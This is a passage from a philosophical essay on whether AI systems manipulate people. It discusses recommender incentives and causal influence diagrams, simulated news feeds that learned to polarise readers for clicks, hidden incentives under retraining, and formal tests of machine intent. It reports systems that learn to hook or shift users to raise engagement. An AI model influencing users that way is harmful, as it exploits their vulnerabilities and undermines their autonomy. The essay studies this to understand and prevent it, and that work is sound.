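Nearly every sentence a chatbot produces is new, so no one has ever selected that exact sentence. It can still meet the explanation condition if it belongs to a kind that training favoured, just as a new orchid flower belongs to a kind that natural selection favoured. An output with no such history is a harder case. Suppose a model trained only to explain chemistry once tells a pupil that her parents will be ashamed if she stops now, and she works until two in the morning. The remark was a fluke, because nothing rewarded remarks of this kind and the model picked up none from its training text.

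Under this condition, the model didn't manipulate her. Her parents may find that hard to accept, since she felt the same shame that a bullying tutor would have caused. But the tutor would have made the remark because it works, and would make it again. The model's remark was a fluke, so there is no reason to expect another. That difference is some justification for using a different word. The answer changes if the developers leave the model unchanged because they notice that pupils who get such remarks study longer, since later remarks then occur partly because they work.

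People also manipulate each other with untried tricks. Iago plants Desdemona's handkerchief once, and he does it because he expects it to inflame Othello. His expectation plays the same role as the feed's record of past successes. A system that chose its words by predicting how a user would react could therefore meet the condition on its first attempt.

However, an influencer's forecast can be wrong. A boy may sulk so transparently that it could never move anybody. He acts manipulatively, but his sulk can't occur because of its tendency to influence people, since it has none. To cover him, the condition has to include behaviour that occurs because the influencer *expects* it to have the influence. With that amendment, all manipulation plausibly meets the condition. The husband who sighs and the husband with the bad back may keep their wives at home equally often, but only the first manipulates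 his wife. Someone who defines manipulation purely by its effects has to deny this difference and accept that a bad back can manipulate people.

### Honest persuasion works too

Meeting the condition isn't enough to make an influence manipulative. Suppose a health service tests five leaflets about a vaccine and keeps the one that leads the most people to get vaccinated, which is also the clearest and most accurate. The leaflet is in every surgery because of its influence on readers, just as the jingle is on the air because of its influence on shoppers, but the leaflet doesn't seem to manipulate anybody. Good teachers keep the explanations that get through to pupils, and honest campaigners repeat the arguments that win people over. Babies probably have round faces partly because such faces moved adults to look after the babies who had them, and babies don't manipulate anyone by having them.

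So a definition has to add something to the explanation condition, and theorists disagree about what. Pepp and her co-authors require that the influence bypass rational decision-making. The leaflet doesn't meet this requirement because it works by informing people. The baby's face is harder to exclude because adults respond to it without deliberating. But they would endorse the response if they thought about it, which is enough to exclude it under a definition like Wood's.

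For influence to be manipulative, Klenk instead adds the condition that the aim of revealing reasons must not explain the choice of means. So whether the leaflet is manipulative depends on why the health service kept it, just as with the two marketers' identical posters. On the account in "Manipulative Machines", the leaflet isn't manipulative, because readers still decided well. Dana's feed is manipulative on both accounts if the photographs bypass her judgment.

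Klenk suggests that an investigator could compare the chosen method with the one someone would have chosen to reveal reasons. With the leaflets, the service could run the same test again and keep the one that best helped readers answer questions about the vaccine's benefits and risks. If a different leaflet won, the first choice evidently left readers understanding less than they could have. If the same one won, that wouldn't show that the service cared about understanding, because the two aims may have coincided on this occasion. The comparison is easier to run than an inquiry into motives, and it can use the same software that picked the leaflet. It depends on a fair measure of whether readers see their reasons, which is hard to find for a feed of photographs.

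### Three defences of "manipulative machines"

Even with a workable condition, we can ask whether "manipulation" is the right word for what the feed does. One defence is that the existing concept already covers machines. People say that platforms manipulate them, and in the Instagram case they can hardly mean that the engineer does. Klenk also reports an unpublished experiment which suggests that ordinary speakers don't share one strict definition. He and two colleagues gave participants short descriptions of clear cases, such as Othello's. Participants agreed that these were manipulation but disagreed about whether the target had been "deceived", "harmed", "played" or "unconsciously influenced".

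That gives the defence less support than it seems to. All four options concern the target, so the answers can't show whether participants would also have required intention. Usage is also weak evidence, because people say that their printer hates them too. Still, Baron pointed out that "I manipulated you; I didn't mean to" sounds odd. Jongepier and Klenk doubt that manipulation has a single core concept. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether the concept covers a recommender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody yet has a fully worked-out theory of manipulation, and that we might revise our judgments about particular tactics if we had one.

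A second defence is that machines don't literally manipulate anyone, but it is useful to talk as if they did. We can say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold without misleading anyone. Talking this way about manipulation warns people about their feeds, while reserving the full accusation for humans, who can feel shame. Klenk speaks figuratively in this way when he says that YouTube's recommender doesn't "stop to ask" whether an extremist video gives a viewer any reason to watch it.

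A figure of speech is a poor basis for a demand. If Dana asks the company to change its feed because it manipulates her, and the company replies that "manipulates" is only a metaphor, she has to start again with another complaint. The metaphor also needs a rule about when it is apt, or people could apply it to alarm clocks and sunsets. The explanation condition, together with a requirement about bypassing judgment, would supply one. But once speakers follow a rule that sorts the cases well, denying that the feed "literally" manipulates Dana adds little except that a machine has no mind to blame.

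The third defence is that we should revise the concept so that it covers machines. Klenk distinguishes a narrow test of a definition, which is whether it captures all and only the cases of manipulation, from a broad test that also considers its moral and practical consequences. He compares definitions to searchlights, since each brings some phenomena into view and leaves others dark. An engineer who believes that manipulation is always hidden will look for hidden influences, add some disclosures, and never examine a chatbot that openly pesters people. Pepp and her co-authors favour a concept that doesn't require intentions because algorithms threaten people's autonomy and well-being, and we want to know where responsibility lies and how to prevent the harm.

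Revising the definition of manipulation has drawbacks. Accusing someone of manipulation carries blame partly because it implies something about their attitude, so the word may lose some of that force if it also applies to mindless software. A definition widened for safety can impose too many requirements on designers, which is Klenk's worry about the one by Kenton and colleagues. He also doubts that anyone has a theory of how to choose between definitions, and thinks it is unresolved how far practical considerations should outweigh how well a definition fits the cases. Appeals to usefulness could let people justify whatever verdict they want.

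Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes new characterisations of both terms for AI, to support stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. The ordinary concept of manipulation stays the same for people. As a result, a chatbot and a salesman could use the same sentence for the same reason, and only the chatbot would count as manipulative. That may be defensible, given how many people a chatbot talks to, but the justification would then be scale and power, and it would be clearer to say so directly.

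Anne Barnhill, in Jongepier and Klenk's collection, advises philosophers not to get bogged down in definitions but to find out what concern people are expressing when they call an influence manipulative. The third of the three defences is the most compatible with this advice. Dana's complaint has two parts, that the photographs play on her loneliness and that the app shows them to her because they do. The company can't do much about how she feels when she sees her friends without her, but it can address the second part by changing what its software keeps and discards. A concept of manipulation that includes the explanation condition would direct attention to that second part.

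## Incentives to influence people in a training objective

The explanation condition concerns how a behaviour came about. Before training a system, a company can also ask whether influencing its users would raise the score it plans to train on. If so, the objective contains an incentive to influence them. The incentive depends only on how people affect the score, so the system doesn't have to want anything. Carroll and colleagues similarly define a system as having an incentive towards a behaviour if that behaviour would increase the reward it receives in training.

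### Two videos

In an invented example, Dana's app has to choose between two videos. The useful one shows her how to mend a bicycle and doesn't change what she wants. The baiting one opens a mystery and never resolves it. She would watch it for less time than the useful one, but it would leave her hooked on the series. The next time she opens the app, she watches whatever it shows her, and she watches for longer if she is hooked.

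| Video | Minutes now | Dana afterwards | Minutes next time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 10 | as she was | 10 | 20 |
| Baiting | 6 | hooked | 30 | 36 |

If the developers train the system on the minutes each video earns immediately, the useful video scores higher, 10 to 6. If they train it on the minutes from both sessions, the baiting video scores higher, 36 to 20. The videos, Dana, and the assumption that more minutes are better are the same in both cases, but the developers add up the minutes over a longer period in the second.

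Most developers discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The baiting video then earns 6 + 30γ and the useful one 10 + 10γ, so baiting has the higher total whenever γ is above 0.2. Even a system that gives the next session only a quarter of the weight of this one would earn more by showing her the baiting video.

A longer horizon can also help users. Suppose the title of a third video promises far more than the video delivers. Dana watches for 12 minutes and feels so cheated that she gives the app only 2 minutes next time. A one-step system would show her this video, because 12 is more than 10, but a two-step system would not, because the video's total of 14 minutes is the lowest of the three. Carroll and colleagues report that reducing clickbait was one of the original motives for optimising long-term measures, but that the same change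 allows slower forms of manipulation, which are harder to detect.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

With two videos, anyone can find the incentive by adding up minutes. For more complicated systems, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a drawing called a causal influence diagram. A square stands for the system's decision, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for utility, the quantities that the developers train the system to increase. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first affects the second, and an arrow into the square shows what the system knows when it decides.

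For Dana's app, the square is the choice of video. Arrows run from it to a circle for whether Dana is hooked and to a diamond for the minutes she watches now. That is the whole diagram under the one-step objective. The baiting video would still hook her, but no arrow leads from the circle to a diamond, so hooking her would be a side effect that adds no utility. The two-step objective adds a diamond for the minutes she watches next time, with an arrow to it from the circle, so a path now runs from the choice of video through the circle to utility.

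Everitt and colleagues call what this path makes possible an instrumental control incentive, because control over the variable is an instrument for gaining utility. The incentive exists if expected utility would change when the variable X took the value that a different decision would have given it, with everything else about the decision unchanged, and this holds for every optimal policy. In symbols, for some alternative decision *d*, E[U with X as *d* would have made it] ≠ E[U].

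The baiting video is the best choice under the two-step objective, with a total of 36 minutes. If Dana watched it for 6 minutes but ended up in the same state as after the useful video, the total would be 16. The 20-minute difference comes entirely from her being hooked. Under the one-step objective, the best choice earns 10 minutes whether or not she is hooked, so there is no incentive to control whether she gets hooked.

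Under this definition, an incentive can exist even when acting on it would reduce total watch time. Suppose Dana, once hooked, would watch for only 13 minutes next time. The baiting video then totals 19 minutes, and the useful one totals 20. But if the useful video could also hook her, it would total 23, so the incentive to hook her is still there. It is just too weak to make up for the 4 minutes that the baiting video loses at the start.

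Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path like this one runs through that variable. If there is no such path, the incentive cannot exist, whatever the numbers are. If there is one, the incentive exists for some numbers, but the diagram doesn't show whether it exists for the actual ones or how strong it is. They acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The results also cover only a single decision, though the choice of a whole policy can count as one.

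The diagram can also suggest a remedy. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a recommender picks posts, the posts may change a user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks on. They propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing her opinions no longer affects the score. For Dana's app, that would mean scoring the next session at the 10 minutes Dana would watch if she weren't hooked. The baiting video would then total 16 and score lower than the useful one. The remedy works only if the model correctly predicts what she would have done before the feed influenced her. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if users saw it alone.

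### A simulated news feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) is an early demonstration of how a system might learn to exploit such a path. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simulated news feed with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system on the total reward from a series of decisions. This resembles the two-step objective.

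Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photographs. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a circle to the diagram for interests that the records don't capture. Recommendations can change those interests, which affect later clicks, so the diagram has a path from recommendations through interests to utility.

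In the simulation, each reader received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five readers were "strong left", moderate left, centrist, moderate right and "strong right". The "strong left" reader started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew on research which found that exposure to opposing views can harden people's own, so they programmed each article from the opposing side to raise a reader's chance of clicking on her own side's articles, up to 75 per cent. The system earned its reward from clicks and learned by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each choice in each situation.

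They then ran the trained system 10,000 times with each reader. With left-wing readers, roughly the first quarter of its recommendations were left-wing and centrist articles, which helped to identify the reader's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although these readers seldom clicked on them. After that it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which the readers now clicked on more often. With right-wing readers, it followed the same pattern with left and right reversed. The centrist reader, whose interests the system had no way to polarise, mostly got centrist articles. The same phases appeared with readers the system had not been trained on.

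Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated readers, so the study can't show how easily real people change. They also chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because a more practical method might have settled on a harmless one. The result is therefore better evidence about what such an objective rewards than about what a large commercial system would learn.

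Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained system with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session, then sticks to whichever source has done best. The rule earned about as much reward. They think this makes the finding more worrying, because repeated training kept producing the polarising policy even though the rule, which didn't depend on polarising anyone, did nearly as well. The comparison also suggests that, in this simulation at least, ruling out the polarising policy would have reduced reward very little.

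They also see a problem with rewarding predicted clicks. If a reader becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that predicts clicks from her old preferences will keep showing her little political content. To avoid this, developers would need to know how her interests would have changed without the feed.

### Recommenders in use

Real platforms have been lengthening their time horizons for years. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how YouTube moved from counting clicks to counting watch time and session length around 2011 and 2012. But many recommenders, like the one-step system that chose Dana's useful video, still rank items by the immediate reaction they predict.

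Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly at Pinterest. In *RecoMind*, they used reinforcement learning to train a system for recommending videos, and tested it against a one-step system on 40 million users. Both systems scored a video by the probability that the user would save it, but the new one also counted expected saves later in the session. Users of the new system watched 8.85 per cent more videos, watched 15.81 per cent more videos for at least ten seconds, and saved 3.69 per cent more.

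This system learned from a simulated user, which consisted of a fixed summary of her interests and a list of the videos she had just seen, with her reactions. The simulation ended when she left the app and had no variable for a lasting change in what she wants, so the training could reward a good order of videos but not a habit that brings her back next week. The discount factor was 0.75, which gives a save ten videos later only about 6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Ben Ayed and colleagues say they want to extend the method across sessions, which would let the training reward such a habit.

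Other tests have already used longer-term rewards. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on 20 per cent of users of the short-video feed run by the Chinese company Kuaishou. Training on the long-term value of a user's relationship with each author raised average watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. The retention gain represents many people on so large a platform. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, in which a system trained on return visits increased clicks on revisited items by about 1 per cent.

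We can't tell from higher figures for watching and returning whether users have changed. In the *RecoMind* test, people may have watched more because the videos came in a better order, which is what Ben Ayed and colleagues were trying to achieve. A system that hooked people would also raise the figures. To distinguish these explanations, a company would have to find out whether users' interests had shifted compared with the control group's, and whether users were glad of the change.

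A field experiment on a large platform shows how a temporary change in people can become lasting. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary campaign to promote a social good ended up making the platform more engaging. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and kept showing them a different mix of posts after it ended. This supports the causal link from users' behaviour to later engagement. It doesn't show that a recommender changed people in order to increase engagement, since the campaign produced the initial change.

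### An incentive that training hides

A system trained on an objective that rewards influence may never learn to exert it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is "present" if the behaviour would improve performance. It is "revealed" if the system would learn the behaviour, at more than chance levels, given enough capacity and training. It is "pursued" if the system actually behaves that way. For example, hooking a user might increase a video app's total viewing time, but if training scores each session separately, it doesn't connect the video shown today with how long the user watches tomorrow.

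Krueger and colleagues tested whether such an incentive stays hidden. In one exercise, a system had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess in any one round was zero for both. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Systems that learned only from each round's error kept guessing close to zero. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups of copies, the systems often learned to guess above 0.5, which made their current predictions worse but later rounds easier.

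They found something similar in a toy news recommender, which could become more accurate either by predicting users better or by making users more predictable. With the outer loop, it became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The users were simulated, and the simulation was built so that their interests would change. The outer loop produced the extra change only in systems that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Moving the copies between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple exercises but not in the recommender.

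The measure of performance was the same with and without the outer loop. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company's repeated retraining of its recommender may work like the outer loop, much as the firm with ten versions of a chatbot selected for anxiety without rewarding it. They argue that understanding a system's incentives requires examining the entire training setup, not only the objective.

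An incentive is therefore different from a selected function, which depends on a system's history. Before training starts, Dana's two-step objective already contains an incentive to hook her, but no behaviour of the system has the function of hooking anyone. A function can also remain after the incentive is gone. Suppose the company responds to complaints by adopting a new objective that rewards videos people are still glad to have watched a week later, but leaves the old software running while it collects viewers' answers. The software keeps showing baiting videos because they used to increase the minutes people watched, although the new objective gives it no incentive to.

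Looking at incentives is more useful for preventing manipulation than looking at history. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, and a company can change a training objective before anyone has cause to complain.

### Intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues treat incentives as one of four axes for describing manipulation by AI systems, alongside intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine the four into a definition, because each is hard to include and hard to leave out.

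A system with an incentive to manipulate people may still not do so. It may have too little data or capacity to find the behaviour, or its training may settle on another policy that scores just as well, like the helpful one available to Ward and colleagues' recommender. If the app never shows anyone the baiting video, it can't learn what effect the video has.

An incentive isn't necessary either, since a language model may have picked up guilt trips from human text. A behaviour can also occur by chance, because many systems try out random choices during training. The two-step app might show Dana the baiting video once in this way. The objective rewards hooking her, she doesn't notice, and she may be worse off. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too lax, because the system does it by accident and not consistently.

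That is why they consider intent. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They admit that there is no agreed way to test for this.

They agree with Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that manipulation probably has to be hidden, so open guilt trips like Mike's are a problem for their view too. It is also unclear what a user would have to know for the influence to count as open. Dana may know that an algorithm picks her videos without knowing that it has learned to favor unresolved mysteries.

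Judging harm requires a baseline for comparison, which is also a problem for target-side definitions. Carroll and colleagues quote a proposal by Richens and co-authors that an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. For a recommender, "without it" could mean a random feed, posts in order of time, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarised without the recommender, in which case a change that leaves them less polarised would count as a departure from their natural course. One suggestion is to ask users what they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on the app next month, but a platform that earns money from their time has a financial incentive not to act on the answer.

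### Tutors and alarms

Some systems are useful only because they act on an incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that decides the order of maths exercises. Developers reward it when pupils learn, so it has an incentive to change what they believe. On a diagram, an arrow runs from the choice of exercise to the pupil's beliefs, and another from her beliefs to her test score. This path has the same shape as the one that runs through Dana being hooked.

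Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. A good warning makes the driver brake, so the collision it predicted does not happen. They conclude that such influence can be good or bad, and that the alarm's influence is unobjectionable because it serves its designers' goal. Carroll and colleagues likewise reject counting all intentional influence as manipulative, since a person can ask a system to influence her, for example because she wants to learn more mathematics.

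Removing a system's incentive to change someone is also different from rewarding it for keeping her the same. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds when they come across good arguments. A feed rewarded for keeping Dana's tastes the same would have an incentive to withhold such arguments from her.

Any account that separates the tutor from the baiting feed has to look beyond the path, to what the influence does or how the developers chose it. On the indifference account, it matters whether the tutor selects exercises even partly because they help the pupil see why an answer is right. Suppose one company rewards its tutor for pupils' results on problems they haven't seen before, and another rewards its tutor when pupils report feeling confident. Doing well on new problems is hard without understanding the subject,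 but a run of easy exercises will make most pupils feel confident. Both objectives reward changes in pupils' beliefs, but only the first is a reasonably good proxy for teaching.

### Choosing what to draw

A diagram can show this difference only if it separates understanding from confidence. With a single circle for "the pupil's beliefs", the two tutors look the same. Dana's circle has the same weakness, because "hooked" could mean that she loves the series (a preference), expects the mystery to end well (a belief), or can't stop watching something she no longer enjoys (something like a compulsion). Most people would object more strongly to an app that aimed at the compulsion.

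Leaving a variable out of a diagram is worse than combining several into one. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had included only the recommender's records of clicks, every path would have run through those records, where designers want the system to have an effect, and the diagram would have looked harmless.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one correct set of variables. The boundary between a person's beliefs and her preferences is unclear, and a trained system may divide up the world differently from people. In that case, its planning wouldn't look like planning to change somebody's mind, even if it had that result. Inspecting the system's internals may help. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that a language model trained only on records of moves in a board game had formed a representation of the board. But a person's state of mind is much less sharply defined than a board position,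 and the system's categories may not translate into ours.

The arrows are uncertain too. Everitt and colleagues note that many of them follow from the developers' design choices, which makes the diagrams easier to draw than other causal models, such as those of a disease. But the arrow from a video to Dana's state of mind is not a design choice, so the company would have to experiment on its users to find out whether it exists.

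## Tests that attribute intent to a system from its choices

An objective can reward hooking a user even if the trained system never shows her anything *in order to* hook her. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system has intent when it reasons or plans about how a behaviour affects an objective. This criterion excludes an app that shows baiting videos at random, but it leaves an investigator unsure what to look for, because a feed can show baiting videos to every late-night user without containing anything that resembles a planner.

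Carroll and colleagues take one suggestion from a paper by Zachary Kenton and co-authors, which describes agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If a system adapts in a way that maintains or increases its influence on a person, its behaviour looks planned. For example, if users grew tired of unresolved mysteries and the app switched to cliffhanger quizzes that held their attention equally well, the switch would be better evidence of intent than any number of baiting videos.

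### Conditions taken from criminal law

Ashton takes his definitions from criminal law and tries to assume as little as possible about how the software works. A system directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims at it. The aim is explicit if the system desires the result, and implicit if the system had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends implicit aims as a description of how courts work, since they can't look inside a defendant's mind. If a man fires a gun at a woman's head when he could have put it down, a court will conclude that he aimed to hurt her.

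But the condition for implicit aims is too broad. Under it, Bob would directly intend to wreck Alice's car, because he could have left his garage alone and knew that this was less likely to wreck it. A motorist who foresees that she might have an accident would directly intend it if she could have stayed at home. Ashton notes part of this problem when he remarks that a very safe self-driving car might decide never to leave the garage. The condition also removes the distinction between direct and oblique intent, which his other definitions need.

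The definition works better with explicit aims alone. Ashton expects a system's creators to set its aim in most cases, so the aim of Dana's app would be minutes watched. He adds that a system also directly intends any result of its action that is necessary for something else it directly intends. Dana won't watch for 30 minutes next time unless she is hooked, so an app that foresees this directly intends to hook her.

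On Ashton's definition, a system obliquely intends a side effect if the system is almost certain that the side effect will follow from its action or from the success of its plan. The second condition covers unreliable plans. Someone who plants a faulty bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance can't be almost certain that the passengers will die, but he obliquely intends their deaths because he can be almost certain that they will die if the bomb explodes as he intends. Similarly, suppose the baiting video hooks only one viewer in ten, but hooked viewers nearly always lose sleep over the series. An app that foresaw this would obliquely intend the lost sleep.

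It is hard to tell how much a trained feed foresees. Ashton doubts that a program exploring at random intends the results of its actions, because it acts to find out what they are. He is more willing to attribute intent to model-free systems. They make no explicit forecasts, but the rewards they have learned to expect carry information about which later situations are desirable, and he treats this as implicit planning.

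Ashton also points out that when developers release a system and stop training it, they arguably commit it to acting in certain ways in future. If its fixed policy would show the baiting video to any lonely user, the system is committed to doing so before a lonely user opens the app. He thinks such a commitment can amount to an intention about the future, as long as the system would also intend the result when the time came.

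### Guaranteeing the result

Bob lit a fire that wrecked Alice's car. He did not intend to wreck it, because he would still have lit the fire if a falling tree had been certain to crush the car anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) formalize this kind of reasoning in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They assume that an agent has probabilities for how the world works and a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is for the agent, and that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends to affect something if, were that thing certain to turn out as it would under the chosen action, some other action would be at least as good.

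Sometimes the test has to treat several outcomes as certain at once. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, and he wants both of them dead. If only one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. They therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if all of them were certain to happen anyway. Here the set contains both deaths, and they count everything in it as something he intends to affect.

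An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result that occurs. A doctor who removes part of a patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend the death. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends a particular result only if it is the best of the results that the agent thinks its action could have.

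Ward and colleagues show that this addition can attribute the wrong intent. Suppose that users sometimes fall asleep with a video app running, which gives its recommender more reward than any other outcome. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep. But because a sleeping user is its best possible result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that it intends users to "watch" in their sleep. The definition also implies that it doesn't intend awake users to watch, even though it chose the videos to get them to do so.

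Their definition also treats every side effect as unintended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) tests it on the aircraft bomber case and proposes a definition of oblique intent that fits the same framework.

Ward and colleagues keep the guarantee and drop the requirement that the result be the best one. On their definition, a system intended a result if guaranteeing that result would have made another policy just as good for the system. In symbols, a system with policy π intended the results Y in the settings W if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

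E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as π would have made it in W]

and this no longer holds if we remove anything from Y or W.

U is the system's total utility, such as the minutes Dana watches, and E is the average over everything left to chance. Y is the result or set of results we are asking about. W lists the settings, or chance circumstances such as a user's taste or whether she nods off, in which we guarantee Y. The left side is the utility the system expects from what it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from behaving differently if Y came out the same anyway. If the right side is at least as large, the system had no reason to prefer π apart from bringing about Y.

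The rule that removes unnecessary elements keeps side effects out of Y. Without it, we could add Alice's car to the insurance money and conclude that Bob intended both. The rule also handles the sleeping user. When she falls asleep, the app accumulates minutes regardless of what it showed her, so guaranteeing those minutes makes no difference and that setting drops out of W. Ward and colleagues prove that a system can't intend a result it doesn't believe it can influence.

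### Dana's two videos

The baiting video led to 6 minutes of viewing now and 30 next time, and the useful one led to 10 each time. Suppose that Dana also loses an hour's sleep after the baiting video, because she lies awake wondering how the mystery ends, and that being tired doesn't change how long she watches. Nothing here is random, so we can ignore W and compare the totals.

| What we guarantee | Baiting video | Useful video |
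|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 20 |
| Dana is hooked | 36 | 40 |
| Dana loses sleep | 36 | 20 |

If Dana will be hooked whatever the app shows her, the useful video brings 10 minutes now and 30 next time, which is more than the baiting video brings. The app then has no reason to choose the baiting video, so on this definition it intended to hook her. If she will lose sleep whatever the app shows her, the useful video still brings only 20 minutes in total. The app still has a reason to bait her, so the lost sleep was a side effect.

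Whether the app intended the lost sleep depends on why she comes back. If she watched for 30 minutes next time only because she was tired, guaranteeing the lost sleep would raise the useful video's total to 40, and the app would have intended the lost sleep. The 6 minutes she spends on the baiting video aren't among the app's reasons either. The app accepts that short session to get a longer one next time, and if we guarantee that she watches for 6 minutes now, the useful video earns only 16.

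Intent in this sense is close to the instrumental control incentives that Everitt and colleagues identify from their diagrams. Ward and colleagues prove that both require a path from the decision through the result to utility. But intent concerns why a system acted as it did, rather than what would be useful to it. In the variant where a hooked Dana would watch for only 13 minutes next time, the app still has an incentive to hook her, but it shows her the useful video and so does not hook her, intentionally or otherwise.

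### Compared with what?

The definition compares a policy with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can change which outcomes count as intended. In Ward and colleagues' example, half of a recommender's users are comedy fans and half are drama fans. A policy that always shows addictive videos, which everybody watches, earns 1 point on average, and one that always shows comedy earns 0.5. If drama fans were guaranteed to watch, the comedy policy would also earn 1, so the addictive policy intended drama fans to watch. It didn't intend comedy fans to watch, since they would have watched the comedies.

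The addictive policy and the helpful one, which matches each user's taste, both earn 1 before we guarantee anything. The smallest set of guaranteed results is therefore empty, so by this comparison the recommender intended nothing. Ward and colleagues say that it intends users to watch, but this holds only if the alternative policy would lose some users.

A recommender may show addictive videos rather than comedies because comedies would have lost viewers. But if suitable videos would have scored just as well, the score doesn't explain why it shows addictive ones instead. Perhaps training happened to find the addictive policy first. That would hardly reassure users, and a company that cited the policy of showing suitable videos as proof of its good intentions could be asked why it wasn't using that policy.

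Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever applies their definition of intent choose a reference set of actions to compare with the one taken. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job pays the same and would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intended to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intended only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including in the set a default action, such as doing nothing, and sometimes whatever society regards as the moral choice.

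Dana's case holds up fairly well under this kind of change. Suppose the alternative is a blank screen, which earns no minutes now and 10 next time. Guaranteeing that Dana is hooked raises the total to 30, which is still less than 36, and the totals are equal only if the 6 minutes are guaranteed as well. So the app intended both the 6 minutes and the hooking compared with a blank screen, but only the hooking compared with the useful video.

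The verdict also depends on which variables the model uses. In a version of the trolley problem that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can send it onto a side track that loops back to the main one, where it will stop only because it hits a man on the track. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, that person counts as intending his death. Similarly, a company could make Dana's lost sleep count as intended by combining it with her being hooked in one variable, or as unintended by using separate variables.

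### Watching for a change of behaviour

All of this assumes we know the system's utility and its beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues also define behavioural intent, which can be tested without knowing either. A system behaviourally intends a result if it changes its policy once the result is guaranteed. In their notation, M is the system's environment, Γ is the rule that gives its policy in any environment, and the test is whether Γ(M) differs from Γ(M with the result guaranteed). As before, the result must not include anything unnecessary.

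A company could apply this test to Dana's app by finding users who were already hooked on the series through television. If the app showed them the useful video but kept showing the baiting one to people who had never seen the series, that would be evidence that it intended to hook people.

Behavioural intent matches the utility-based definition under two assumptions. The system must find the best policy however its circumstances change, and it must keep its old policy only if that still earns strictly more than the alternative. Real systems often break the first assumption. Suppose Dana's feed can't tell who is hooked and has learned to show baiting videos to anyone who is up late. It will show them to hooked users too, so by the behavioural test it doesn't intend to hook anyone. It still meets the explanation condition, since the baiting videos are in the feed partly because they hooked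 people in the past. Behavioural intent and the explanation condition can therefore give different answers for any system that has stopped adapting.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the test with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin that is normally at the far right of the level. Other researchers had found that a system trained on this version kept running right even when they put the coin directly in front of it. Because the system didn't change its policy when the coin was guaranteed, collecting it was not the reason for running right, or at least not a sufficient reason. A system trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was and stopped heading for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that this second system intended to get the coin. Both systems had earned their reward from coins, so the objective alone would not have distinguished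 them.

### GPT-4 and the ambulance

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, then gave it the same prompt with an added sentence that made some result certain. If the meaning of the answer changed, they counted the result as intended. In one case, a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call an emergency number and not to treat himself. When the message also said an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that it had intended to get him medical help.

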